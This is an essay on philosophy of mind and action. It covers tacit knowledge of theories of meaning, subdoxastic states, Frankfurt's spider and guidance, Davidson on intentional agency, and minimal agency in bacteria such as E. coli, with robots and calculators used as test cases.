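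This also helps with a puzzle that Wright noticed in Evans's account. The compositional theory has twenty-one axioms, but Evans credits the speaker with only twenty states. His description of each word's state already covered how that word combines with words of the other kind, so the rule of combination added nothing. Yet the theory is useless without that rule. Davies considered a third theory, which builds the rule into each predicate's axiom. On this theory, *F* followed by any name is true if and only if what the name stands for is bald. That leaves twenty axioms, one for each state.

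In the subtitle of his paper, Davies asks whether a five per cent difference can matter. It can, because the way a speaker revises her understanding could show whether she tacitly knows a theory with twenty axioms or one with twenty-one. She might learn from one *F* sentence that putting a predicate before a name says how things *were*, not how they are. She will then read all hundred sentences as past tense if she has a single state for combining words, but only the ten *F* sentences if she has a separate copy of the rule for each predicate.

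*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning? (2020)* doubts that revision solves the problem of the grid. If an uninformed supply of nutrients can imitate the right pattern of loss, some equally uninformed mechanism might imitate the right pattern of revision. The post also says that Davies never fully explains what makes such a process informational rather than merely causal. The complaint is fair, but revision is much harder to imitate than loss. The grid can lose ten sentences just by ceasing to work in ten places, but to revise them it has to put Jack in place of John in nine other cells while leaving "bald", "happy" and the rest alone. A mechanism that did this reliably would be handling the name's contribution separately from the predicates', and it would be hard to say why such a mechanism didn't count as a state for the name.

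### Wright's objections

Wright has a more basic objection. Suppose the evidence does show that one inner state is involved whenever a speaker understands a sentence containing *a*. We could report this by keeping the list of a hundred meanings and adding a note about the brain, such as "a single state helps to cause her understanding of these ten sentences". That note doesn't mention John, so Wright asks why we should credit her with a state about what the name stands for.

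Alexander Miller replied that a theory judged by whether it delivers the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are about. The case of Jack gives a further reason to resist Wright. From the note we can predict that ten judgements will change together, but not what they will change *to*. To predict that, we have to say that the state first linked the name to John and now links it to Jack. This is close to the axiom itself, but it doesn't follow that the speaker has any grasp of the axiom.

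Wright also objects that Evans's account is circular. Evans says that a speaker tacitly knows what *a* stands for if she is disposed to judge correctly when she hears it with any predicate that she tacitly knows, and he explains tacit knowledge of predicates in the same way, in terms of names. Wright admits that we ordinarily think about understanding words like this, but he expects the description of a disposition to avoid the circle. The circle is probably harmless. If a locksmith describes a key as the thing that turns a certain lock, and the lock as the thing that the key turns, we can still check whether a given pair of objects fits the description.

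Wright's last complaint is about method. If Evans were right, philosophers who construct theories of meaning ought to be collecting data on how people learn and lose their languages, and hardly any of them do. Wright would like a more modest account of their work, modelled on the study of homing pigeons. We could write a program that takes in whatever a pigeon can sense and gives the direction of home, and then investigate how the bird's brain embodies it. Nobody would suppose that the pigeon knew what was in the program. The aim would be to understand pigeons as "a sophisticated sort of mechanism". Wright sees no reason why each axiom of the program should correspond to one state of the bird.

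This commits us to less than Evans's view does, but the difference may disappear when we ask which program a pigeon embodies. Two programs could send the pigeon home by the same route, so to find out which one it embodies, we would have to investigate which parts of the bird cause what. The mirror constraint calls for the same sort of evidence.

### Why Davies doubted that networks qualify

Around 1990 Davies put the account into a more general form, which applies to machines as well as speakers. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it meets three conditions:

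1. *Semantic description.* The states that go into the process and come out of it have meanings, so that there is something for the rule to be about.
2. *Causal systematicity.* All the steps that fit the rule have a common causal explanation, in that one mechanism is responsible for them.
3. *Syntactic structure.* The inputs that the rule groups together share a physical property, which goes with their shared meaning and sets off the mechanism.

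In Evans's language, some physical feature of the speaker would have to be the same whenever she hears *Fa*, *Ga* or *Ha*, much as the letter *a* is common to all three sentences. This feature would have to stand for John and engage the same mechanism every time.

Davies doubted that connectionist networks usually meet these conditions. Such a network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Nobody writes rules into it; training adjusts the strengths little by little until the outputs are right. In many networks a meaning is spread over a large number of units, in a pattern that varies with the context. In an example from Paul Smolensky, who defended such networks, the part of the pattern for coffee may differ between a cup of coffee and a can of coffee. If so, there is no fixed inner item for a mechanism to respond to. The network may behave just as a rule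 about coffee would require, but only because many overlapping influences happen to add up to the right result, so in Quine's terms the rule merely fits the network.

One objection is that this puts the network in the same class as the list of a hundred sentences, which also has no common cause behind its right answers. But the list is useless for any sentence that isn't on it, whereas a trained network often handles new ones, and something inside it has to explain that. Davies could reply that the explanation need not be a *rule*, which seems fair. Still, his conditions don't exclude all networks. A network would meet them if training happened to give it a stable pattern for *a* that played the same role in all ten sentences. We can't tell from how a network was made whether this has happened, so we have to look inside it, as the philosopher Céline Budding has since proposed for language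 models.

### States that are not beliefs

Even if a speaker has one state for each axiom, these states may not count as knowledge, because knowledge of a fact normally requires belief. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that the states that store our grammar are not beliefs, though they help to produce beliefs. He calls them subdoxastic, from the Greek word for belief.

Besides grammar, he cites an experiment by Bela Julesz, who showed people two identical patterns of random dots, one to each eye. They saw a flat surface. When Julesz shifted part of one pattern sideways, that part appeared to float in front of the rest or behind it. Something in the viewers must have measured the difference between the two images, but they could report only that some dots looked nearer.

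Stich thinks two features separate beliefs from states like these. The first is that people have access to their beliefs. A cooperative adult can bring a belief to mind and will generally report it if asked. People can't do this with the rules of their grammar. Thomas Nagel thought that speakers often recognise a rule as their own when somebody formulates it well, as a patient in psychoanalysis may come to acknowledge a hidden motive. This may happen with simple rules, but Stich doubts that it could happen with most of the rules linguists propose, because they are too abstract and technical.

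The other feature is that beliefs combine freely. Suppose that *r* is a rule of English, and you come to believe that if *r* is a rule of English, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that *r* is a rule, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But you won't draw that conclusion if your brain merely uses *r* when you listen to people talk, because the rule, though it is in you, is cut off from nearly everything else you think.

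Gilbert Harman held that we infer how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces, and that we use stimulations of the retina as we use beliefs in inference. He concluded that there is some reason to say we believe these stimulations. Stich agrees that something very like inference probably goes on at this level, but he rejects the assumption that only beliefs can take part in it. Stich's view is better, because if we called retinal stimulations beliefs, we would need another word for the states we can report, reconsider and use.

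For systems without minds, it matters which of Stich's two features is essential. A system with no experiences can't bring anything to mind, but its states might still combine freely. A later blog post, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a person who can call a rule of grammar to mind and judge that it is true, but never draws any conclusion from it, even about Chomsky. It is natural to tell her that she has overlooked something, which suggests that she does believe the rule. So free combination may not be necessary for belief. It is harder to say whether free combination would be enough in a system with no conscious access, and Stich would be reluctant to call such a system's states beliefs.

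### The rat and the poison

Evans explained why free combination matters. A rat that has been sick after eating something will avoid that food, and we might casually say it believes the food is poisonous. A person who believes this can act on it in many ways, depending on what else she believes and wants. In Wright's version of the example, she may avoid the food herself and keep it away from her family, or feed it to them. She may take a little every day to build up resistance, a moderate dose to get out of an obligation, or a large one to kill herself. The rat just avoids the food, so saying that it has a belief adds nothing to saying that the food made it ill and it now stays away. Wright says he would feel differently about a rat that moved the food to an enemy's feeding place or slipped some into the experimenter's tea.

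The bird that avoids monarch butterflies is much like this rat, and on Dretske's theory the meaning of the bird's inner state does explain its behaviour. The two views are compatible if a state can carry information, and even misinform, without being a belief. Real rats may also turn out to be more flexible than Evans's rat, just as real wasps were more flexible than described, but this would only show that he chose a poor example.

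Tacit knowledge of an axiom does worse on this test than the rat's state. We can at least imagine what a more sophisticated rat would do. The state that links *a* to John contributes only to understanding sentences that contain *a*. Wright asks what other use a speaker might make of it if her desires were different, and can't think of any. John Campbell objects that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, doesn't serve many projects either. But somebody who knows the plot can use it to pass an examination, spoil the book for a friend or win a bet, depending on what she wants.

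Evans's argument works better for rules of grammar than for names. An ordinary speaker who is asked who John is will point to him, and she can avoid using his name if she wants to keep a secret. That looks like belief, and Wright grants that matters are quite different once knowledge of an axiom is explicit. Waights Hickman describes a "cognitivist" view that goes further, on which even implicit knowledge of how words combine is genuine propositional knowledge and accessible to reason. This is plausible for word meanings, which people argue about and look up in dictionaries, but much harder to believe for the rule behind "eager" and "easy", because most people who follow it have never thought about it.

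Evans kept the phrase "tacit knowledge" but said it did not refer to the same kind of state as "belief" and "knowledge" normally do. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why we should then use the phrase at all. Such a state has no connection with reasons, justification or concepts, and the post concludes that it "isn't any form of knowledge", which is correct on the ordinary meaning of the word.

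### The spare heart and the calculator

Heal shows how little the mirror constraint requires. She imagines that you carry a spare heart, which you test when you want to know what climbing three flights of stairs will do to somebody's pulse. The heart's size, layout and muscle resilience each affect a whole group of your answers, just as the axioms of a good theory of hearts would. By the definition, you therefore have a tacit theory of the heart because you have a heart you can test. Davies's condition about meaning at least excludes the heart on its own, because its beats are answers only when somebody uses it to answer a question.

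A pocket calculator doesn't need anyone to carry it about in this way, and it is a fairer test of what the account allows a thing without a mind. There are 10,000 ways to add one number from 0 to 99 to another. A calculator could store all 10,000 answers, or it could add column by column, using 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. From the outside, the two designs are indistinguishable. But if the part responsible for 7 + 5 goes wrong, the calculator that works by columns will make a mistake whenever a 7 in the first number lines up with a 5 in the second, which happens in 199 of the 10,000 sums. The calculator with the stored answers will get one sum wrong. So there is a fact about which method a calculator uses, and this fact doesn't depend on consciousness, beliefs or how anybody describes it. This is more than Dennett's intentional stance offers, because it would treat both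 calculators alike.

But the calculator doesn't believe that 7 + 5 is 12. It can't use the sum to work out whether there are enough chairs for dinner, and it has no reason for its answer. It meets even Davies's first condition only because people use its digits to stand for numbers.

The rules in a speaker's head are no better connected to her reasons than the calculator's are to anything of its own, but their results help to form her beliefs, while the calculator's results go to a display for somebody else to read. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example of Ernest LePore's in which Cinderella hears Arabella shout "It's almost midnight!" and starts to run. Cinderella's grammar, whether or not it deserves to be called knowledge, has helped to give her a belief about what Arabella said. She can act on that belief, doubt it, or repeat it to someone else.

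## The spider and the puppeteer: moving and being moved

Cinderella runs because she believes it is almost midnight. According to the standard theory of action, her running is something she does because it has this sort of cause. A spider crossing the kitchen floor may have no beliefs, yet it seems to be doing something too. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt compared a walking spider with one whose legs make the same movements because a boy is pulling strings he has tied to them. The first spider moves its own legs, but the boy moves the second spider's legs.

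Frankfurt thought this was the same contrast as the one between a woman who raises her arm and a woman whose arm goes up because somebody else lifts it. He concluded that philosophers can't explain the contrast with "concepts which are inapplicable to spiders". The lecture slides *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* break his reasoning into five steps:

1. In the lives of spiders there is a contrast between actions and mere happenings.
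2. The contrast in the lives of humans is the same one.
3. Spiders have no intentions and don't deliberate.
4. So, by 1 and 3, intention can't explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So, by 2 and 4, intention can't explain it in humans either.

The third step is probably true, but it doesn't rule out simpler mental states. In *Animal Agency*, Steward (2022) suggests that an animal might see things, want things and try to get them without having anything as sophisticated as a belief or an intention. If spiders have states like these, a less demanding version of the standard theory could cover them.

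The second step is easier to doubt. A horse or a car can stop by itself or because something blocks the road, but we can't learn how brakes work by studying how a horse stops by itself. Similarly, the contrast between moving and being moved could depend on intentions in people and on something simpler in spiders. Anyone who argues this still has to explain why both the woman and the spider count as acting.

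### Spilling the coffee

Donald Davidson gave the best-known account of action in terms of intention. His essay "Agency" (1971, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) begins with an ordinary morning. He gets up, shaves, goes downstairs, stumbles on the edge of a rug and spills his coffee while fumbling for the newspaper. He asks which of these things he did and which happened to him.

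The sentence "He spilled the coffee" can be true in three ways. He may have spilled it on purpose. He may have emptied his cup on purpose, wrongly thinking it held tea. Spilling the coffee was then unintentional, but it was still his action. Or somebody may have jiggled his hand, in which case he wasn't the agent, though it is still true that he spilled the coffee.

In the second case, but not the third, he was doing *something* on purpose. He meant to empty the cup, and his emptying the cup and his spilling the coffee are one event under two descriptions. Davidson therefore proposed that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what he did was intentional under some description. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain. That man is Polonius, so killing Polonius is something Hamlet does, even though he doesn't kill Polonius intentionally.

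The proposal also explains why mistakes can be actions. Nobody can misread a sign on purpose, except by pretending to, but someone who misreads a sign is still reading it on purpose. The proposal does not require people to know much about their own movements either. A man tying his shoelaces may be unable to describe what his fingers are doing, but Davidson thinks it is enough that the man knows he is moving them in whatever way it takes to tie his shoes.

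By this criterion, the walking spider acts only if it does something intentionally, and for Davidson, doing something intentionally requires a belief as well as a desire. A cook who adds sage to a stew to improve it wants a better stew and believes that sage will help. The spider would need some belief about what walking will achieve.

Davidson denied that animals without language have beliefs. One argument for this starts from how hard it is to say what an animal believes. Steward illustrates it with an example from Stich. We may say that a dog believes the cat is up the tree, but it isn't obvious that the dog distinguishes cats from the squirrels it also chases, or trees from bushes. If we have no idea which concepts to use to describe the dog's belief, perhaps the dog doesn't have one.

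In 1982 Davidson argued that having a belief requires understanding that beliefs can be false. If you are sure there is a coin in your pocket and then find the pocket empty, you are surprised. He thought this surprise involves noticing a difference between what you believed and how things are, which requires the concept of a belief. He thought creatures get this concept by talking to one another and interpreting what the others say.

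Neither argument is convincing. A tourist who can't translate a Japanese sign doesn't conclude that it is meaningless, and our trouble putting the dog's belief into English may only reflect the limits of English. As for surprise, the dog that backs away from a stranger in its owner's coat seems to have corrected a mistake without having any thoughts about beliefs. Davidson would say that the dog has merely changed its response, but then he needs a reason other than the dog's lack of language to describe the person and the dog so differently.

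Even philosophers who start from intentional action needn't exclude animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this approach to Elizabeth Anscombe as well as Davidson, and Anscombe allowed that a cat stalking a bird can have an intention, although it can't express one. Nest-building is a less clear case. Steward describes birds choosing moss and grass and weaving them into a nest. A bird in its first breeding season may have no idea that eggs and chicks will follow, so one can doubt that it intends to build a nest. But it would be strange to conclude that nest-building merely happens to the bird.

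### The climber

Even for people, having the right mental states is not enough for intentional action. Davidson himself gave the standard example, a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This thought unnerves him so much that his hand slackens and the rope slips. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go, and they cause him to let go, but he never chooses to and he doesn't do it intentionally.

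The standard theory requires mental states to cause an action "in the right way" to exclude cases like this. Philosophers call the wrong ways deviant causal chains. Some of these chains go wrong only after the agent has acted. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man certainly fired the gun, and the only question is whether he killed his enemy intentionally.

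David Armstrong, who modelled knowledge on the thermometer, suggested that events must roughly follow the course the agent had in mind. This may handle the case of the pigs, where the plan went from trigger to bullet to wound. It doesn't help with the climber, who had no plan for how his wish would make his fingers open. We could add that his desire and belief must first make him want to loosen his hold, and that this new want must then cause him to loosen it. But the new want could unnerve him just as the old one did. Davidson still believed that reasons are causes, but he despaired of spelling out how they must cause an action.

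In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) discusses Markus Schlosser's proposal that a mental state must cause the movement because of its content, or what the state is about. On this view, the climber's nervousness breaks the connection because it isn't about anything. Di Nucci replies that the content matters at every step. The thought of dropping his companion made the man nervous, while the thought of a drink after the climb wouldn't have, and loosening one's hold is just what nervous people do.

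This reply is only half right. A climber who was desperate *not* to drop his companion might lose his grip in the same way. The man's thoughts explain why he became nervous, but once he was nervous, his hand would have opened whatever he wanted it to do. This fits Di Nucci's view that we refuse to call the loosening intentional because the climber has lost control of his hand. To him, this suggests that a theory of action should mention control, which the causal theory doesn't. He admits that our intuitions alone can't prove this, since a causal theory might explain them another way, but he argues that the leading attempts to do so fail.

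Replacing beliefs with simpler states, as Steward suggests we might do for animals, doesn't avoid the problem. A cat on a wall may want to land on the bird below, tremble with excitement, slip and land on it. The cat's desire caused the landing, but the cat fell and did not pounce.

### Guidance

Frankfurt instead looks at what happens during the movement, not at what came before it. For him, a movement is an action if the agent guides it as it happens. The climber isn't guiding his fingers when they slip. If a walking spider's leg is about to catch on a crumb, the spider lifts it higher, but when the spider is on strings, the boy has to lift it.

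Frankfurt begins with the more general idea of *purposive* behaviour. In the passage that Di Nucci quotes, behaviour is purposive when it meets two conditions:

1. its course is subject to adjustments that make up for forces which would otherwise interfere with it;
2. whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustment.

The second condition excludes accidental corrections. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a rolling ball off course, bounces off a wall and pushes the ball back. The same gust caused both the error and the correction, so nothing was keeping the ball on course.

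Guidance doesn't require actual adjustments. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. He is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the brake or the wheel. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so more or less effectively. If he fell asleep, the car might follow exactly the same path, but he would no longer be guiding it.

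Purposive behaviour is not always action, however. As Carafa explains, Frankfurt's example is the pupil of the eye, which widens when the light fades. This movement is purposive, but the person doesn't guide it; a mechanism in her does. For Frankfurt, then, an action is a purposive movement that the agent guides.

The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that guidance depends on the mental states it was supposed to replace. The driver can't be satisfied with the car's speed unless he has some desire about its motion, and it is natural to say that he coasts *because* he wants to. Di Nucci answers that the driver may only want to get home. Coasting doesn't prevent this, so he lets the car roll without needing a separate intention to coast. This is a good answer to a theory that requires a matching desire or intention for every action. But the driver still wants to get home, and if he wanted nothing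 at all, it is hard to see what would count as the car going wrong. Guidance in people probably does involve mental states. Frankfurt can accept this as long as something else, such as a need, can play the same part in spiders.

Guidance may also be too strong a requirement for some actions. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, contrasts a leopard, which may guide its attack from start to finish, with a frog that shoots out its tongue at a fly, which she calls "point-and-shoot" behaviour. If the frog can't correct its tongue in flight, Frankfurt has to say either that the frog acts only in taking aim, or that readiness to correct isn't essential to action. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems in several recent theories that build on Frankfurt's idea, and recommends Anscombe's approach instead. On that approach, as Kelley describes it, an action shows the agent's awareness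 of what she is doing, which would be difficult to establish in a spider.

### A robot's leg

In the knee of a walking robot, a sensor measures the angle of the joint, a circuit compares it with the angle the program specifies, and a motor turns the joint to reduce the difference. Engineers call this a servo. If somebody pushes the leg, it pushes back. The push alone doesn't explain this, since a leg with the power off would give way. The leg's behaviour is therefore purposive in Frankfurt's sense. When nobody is pushing, the servo is still ready to correct the leg, as the driver is ready to brake.

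This only makes the leg's movement comparable to the pupil's. For the movement to be an action, an agent would have to be guiding it, and the only candidates are the whole robot or its operator. Frankfurt distinguishes guidance by a creature from guidance by a mechanism inside the creature, but his definition of purposive behaviour gives no test for telling them apart.

One plausible test is how much of the creature can influence the movement. A woman reaching for her cup can stop halfway if the telephone rings, but she can't stop her pupils from widening. A walking spider may freeze when a shadow passes over it, or turn towards a trembling in its web, so its leg movements depend on much more than the state of its legs. A servo in a simple factory arm responds only to one angle, but a robot with cameras and a sense of balance may shorten its stride on ice, or stop what it is doing and walk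 to its charger. By this test, the robot's steps are more like the spider's than like the widening of a pupil.

A defender of Frankfurt could say that the robot merely imitates a creature that acts. But the boy can tie strings to a clockwork spider too. The toy's walking when he has wound it up is obviously different from its "walking" when he pulls the strings, yet hardly anyone would infer that the wound-up toy acts as a woman does when she raises her arm. So the contrast we notice in the real spider might only be between movements that come from inside a thing and movements that come from outside it.

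Frankfurt can answer that the toy keeps turning its legs when it hits the skirting board, whereas a real spider goes round. This distinguishes the spider from the toy, but not from the robot, which also goes round. Either the robot acts, or the spider has something besides guidance that the robot lacks.

### Agents and patients

In the *Physics*, Aristotle discusses the relation between what brings about a change and what undergoes it. He holds that when a teacher teaches a pupil, the teaching and the learning are a single change, which takes place in the pupil. We call it teaching in so far as it comes from the teacher and learning in so far as the pupil undergoes it. He compares it to the road between Thebes and Athens, which is the same road in both directions, though travelling one way is not the same as travelling the other.

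The teacher in this example has a mind, but he is the agent because the change comes from him. A change can also come from something that doesn't think. When a fire heats a pot, the heating and the pot's getting hot are one change, with the fire as agent and the pot as patient. Likewise, when the boy lifts the spider's leg with a string, he is the agent and the leg is the patient.

Hyman takes an action to be the causing of a change, not the change itself, but he doesn't require agents to think either. On his view, a heart acts when it pumps blood, and the sun acts when it melts butter. He thinks it is a fallacy to assume that whatever is active acts voluntarily. Even when someone frogmarches a man down the street, the man is the agent of his own walking, though he is also the patient of the other person's action.

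Alvarez and Hyman count acid as an agent when it dissolves zinc, so being an agent in their sense doesn't require a mind. Calling the acid an agent needn't mean that it has some special power to make things happen, since they expressly decline to defend the doctrine that "cause" has one meaning when we apply it to agents and another when we apply it to events.

Action in Hyman's sense doesn't require guidance either, since the acid makes no adjustments. Something can also be guidance without being action in this sense. Hyman doesn't count holding one's breath as an action, because it prevents a change rather than causing one. The coasting driver likewise causes no change in the car's motion while he leaves the controls alone, so on Hyman's definition he isn't acting on the car, although he is guiding it.

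Kelley objects that the acid doesn't succeed by its own lights when it erodes metal, because it "has no lights at all". She is interested in actions that meet a standard the agent itself sets, and one of her examples is a squirrel that jumps out of a tree rather than being pushed. She suspects that these are the only genuine actions, but leaves the argument for that to other work. Without that argument, the acid and the squirrel can both be agents, in different senses. The spider's feet push grains of dust about even when the boy is pulling its strings, so the strings don't affect whether it is an agent in the acid's sense, though they do affect whether it is succeeding at anything of its own.

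Kelley, however, says that a sunflower growing towards the sun may have a goal but doesn't succeed by its own lights, because no psychological or representational state is involved. If that is right, Frankfurt's spider needs at least a simple mind to act in her sense.

### Settling what the body does

Steward thinks people can act without meaning to, as when a man absorbed in a book scratches his ear, or a woman listening to a lecture fiddles with her necklace, a habit she may even dislike. These are actions, in Steward's view, because they are due to the man and the woman, as the walking spider's steps are due to the spider. A follower of Davidson could say that the man intended to relieve an itch, but it is much harder to find an intention behind the fiddling.

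Steward concludes that attributing a movement to an agent is different from attributing it to the agent's mental states. For her, an agent is something that *has* a body and isn't merely a body, and it acts when it settles what its body does. This definition would exclude a software agent with no body. She thinks that having a body in this sense probably requires some mental capacities. But it doesn't follow that those capacities are directly involved every time the agent moves, just as someone who can read isn't always reading.

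Steward doubts that the paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims with tiny hairs called cilia, qualifies. It isn't clear that we should say the creature *beats* its cilia. One reason for doubt is that a single cell seems unlikely to support consciousness or thought. The other is that there may be nothing for the paramecium to settle. Steward cites research from 1924 and 1930 which found that the direction a paramecium swims depends on a fairly small number of factors, including the temperature and acidity of the water. She wouldn't be surprised if a manageable list of such factors predicted nearly all its movements.

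If so, the paramecium would be like a robot or a self-driving car. Its biological program and its surroundings would settle where it goes, and it would no more be acting than an unconscious man is acting when somebody throws him off a roof. A cow wandering across a field seems different. It isn't free to give up grazing, but on this view it makes movements happen that did not have to happen in just that way or at just that moment, even given everything that had happened before. (Biologists who define minimal agency by the way an organism keeps itself alive are more generous to single cells.)

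Predictability can't disqualify the paramecium as an agent. A man who orders the same drink in the same pub every Friday is easy to predict, but he is still acting when he orders it. Steward needs the stronger claim that, when an agent acts, the past leaves open exactly what will happen. But the past might not leave anything open. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future, and Kelley points out that Steward's view then seems to imply that there are no actions at all. Kelley would accept only the weaker claim that settling what the past leaves open distinguishes one important form of action.

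The objection is strong because we are much surer that people act than that physics is indeterministic. If physicists discovered deterministic laws underneath quantum mechanics, nobody would conclude that people had never made tea. Steward could reply that since people obviously do make tea, determinism must be false. But it would be surprising if we could learn something so fundamental about physics from the fact that people make tea.

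Indeterminism isn't enough for agency. Suppose an engineer fits a self-driving car with a device that chooses between equally good routes according to when a radioactive atom decays. The past no longer determines which way the car will go, but the car is no more of an agent than before, because chance now determines the route. Steward admits that much more needs to be said about how a result can come about neither by necessity nor by chance. Until somebody explains this, we can't tell whether the cow does it and the car doesn't.

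Steward also considers an alternative modelled on Dennett's intentional stance, on which agents are the things whose behaviour we predict better by considering their perceptions and goals. This test doesn't depend on physics, but the self-driving car passes it easily. A pedestrian who sees one approaching a crossing predicts that it will stop if it has detected her, and thinking about its circuits wouldn't help her.

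One could also keep the idea of settling and drop the indeterminism. An animal would then settle what its body does when the movement depends on the animal as a whole, not just on one of its parts or on somebody else. The reader settles that his hand goes to his ear, though he isn't thinking about it, but the climber doesn't settle that his hand opens. The spider settles where its feet go until the boy takes hold of the strings. But then we can't exclude the self-driving car just because its program and surroundings determine its route, since the spider's nervous system and surroundings may determine the spider's route just as strictly.

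## The bacterium and the plant: goal-directed behaviour without a nervous system

In the late 1950s David Rogers, a biologist at Vanderbilt University, filmed a white blood cell called a neutrophil crawling after a bacterium among red blood cells. The neutrophil follows the zigzagging bacterium for some time, then catches and engulfs it. The John Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) describes the film as a possible example of agency, which it defines as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment.

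Most people who watch the film see a chase, but that proves little, because people also see chases between the triangles in Heider and Simmel's film. Neither cell has a nervous system. To judge whether a single cell acts, we need to know what produces its movements. Biologists know this best for *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium.

### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

*E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating several thin filaments called flagella. When their motors all turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a run. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a more or less random direction. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single bacteria with a tracking microscope in 1972 and found that an average run lasted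 about a second and an average tumble about a tenth of a second.

The cell tumbles less often while the sugar around it is increasing, so runs that happen to go up the gradient last longer than the others. The cell therefore gradually drifts towards more sugar, even though it can't steer. A walker in thick fog could climb a hill the same way, by setting off in random directions and walking for longer whenever the ground was rising.

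The signal gets from the sugar to the motors in four steps:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane have one end outside and one end inside. While little sugar is binding to them, they keep an enzyme called CheA active.
2. CheA attaches phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY.
3. CheY with phosphate attached drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles.
4. When more sugar binds, CheA becomes less active and less CheY carries phosphate, so the run goes on. Another protein keeps stripping the phosphate off, so old signals soon fade.

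With nothing else, a cell surrounded by sugar would hardly ever tumble, and it would respond no differently when things got better still. *E. coli* avoids this by attaching small chemical tags, methyl groups, to its receptors, which make them more active. In a simplified version of the model that Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler published in 1997,

dm/dt = a − bA

Here m is the average number of methyl groups on a receptor and A is the receptors' activity. One enzyme adds methyl groups at a steady rate, a. Another removes them only from active receptors, at the rate bA. The number of methyl groups stops changing when A = a/b. This value doesn't depend on the amount of sugar, so the cell returns to the same rate of tumbling in a weak solution and a strong one. In 1999, Uri Alon and colleagues confirmed that cells return to their earlier rate even with up to fifty times the usual amount of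 the enzyme that adds methyl groups. The rate itself differed from that of normal cells, as the formula predicts.

When the sugar increases, A falls within a fraction of a second, but the methyl groups take several seconds to build up and restore it. The number of methyl groups reflects how much sugar there was a few seconds ago, and the cell's tumbling depends on the difference between that level and the current one. Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg found in 1986 that *E. coli* in effect compares the last second with the three seconds before it. A much longer memory would be useless, because collisions with water molecules turn the cell by about 90 degrees in ten seconds.

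In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a solution with more of an attractive chemical. The concentration was the same throughout the new solution, but for a while the bacteria swam smoothly, as they do when moving up a gradient. The methyl groups stand in for an earlier concentration much as the arms of Watt's governor stand in for the speed of the engine, and both can be wrong. However, a bacterium that swims the wrong way may itself go hungry, whereas a governor's error harms the mill owner.

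At most, *E. coli* could know that there is more sugar now than there was before. It does not know where the sugar is, because nothing in the cell represents a place or a direction.

### Four accounts of minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, start from a description they hope is uncontroversial. An agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They derive three conditions from this:

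1. *Individuality.* The system sets itself apart from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the line.
2. *Interactional asymmetry.* The system is a source of activity in its environment and doesn't merely undergo the effects of outside forces.
3. *Normativity.* The system regulates this activity in relation to a norm.

An observer can treat a table, a pen and a lamp as one system, a workplace, but nothing in the objects makes them one. If every individual needed an observer to mark it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A bacterium doesn't need an observer to mark it out, because it makes its own membrane and the parts inside it.

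The second condition is meant to separate a bacterium that swims up a gradient from one that drifts in a current. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and controls its flight with very small movements, yet gliding still seems to be something it does. Supplying the energy therefore doesn't seem to be what makes something the agent. They also think a purely statistical test, which looks for changes in the system that precede changes around it, is not enough.

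The third condition is needed because a man with Parkinson's disease supplies the energy for his tremor, but the tremor isn't something he does. Combining the conditions, Barandiaran and colleagues define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. *E. coli* seems to qualify, since it regulates where it goes and so gets the food it uses to rebuild itself.

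One difficulty is that, as Julius Adler found in 1969, bacteria also swim towards some chemicals they can't digest, and mutants unable to use a certain sugar may still swim towards it. The cell responds to what binds to its receptors, not to whether it is being fed. In 2010 Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo described a simulated bacterium whose metabolism controlled its tumbling directly, so that it approached only what it could use. The simulated cell does better than Adler's real ones at checking whether a norm is satisfied. But it would be too strict to make that check a requirement for regulating in relation to a norm, because people also eat sweeteners that don't nourish them.

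Tyler Burge's 2010 account of primitive agency emphasises coordination. *Agency in the Natural World* (Pollon, 2019) quotes Burge as saying that action is functioning, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its central behavioural capacities and not just from its subsystems. When a paramecium eats, for example, the whole organism turns so that its gullet faces the food. Proteins also pass through its membrane, but this doesn't involve the whole organism, so it isn't something the paramecium does.

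Pollon objects that Burge never explains what "central" means in an organism with no brain. In larger animals, the central processes are roughly those that the central nervous system controls. The obvious equivalent in a paramecium is its nucleus, but the nucleus helps to regulate almost everything a cell does, so all of its behaviour would count as action. *E. coli* has no nucleus. Burge could drop the word "central" and keep the requirement of coordination, which a bacterium's run satisfies because it moves the whole cell. But coughing also involves the whole body and serves a purpose, and Burge doesn't normally count it as an action, so he needs something more than coordination.

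Pollon's own suggestion is that the simplest agents move around to reach the best overall place, given several features of their surroundings that may favour different places. This is easier to test because *E. coli* responds to temperature and acidity as well as to chemicals, so an experimenter can make these conflict and see where the cells end up.

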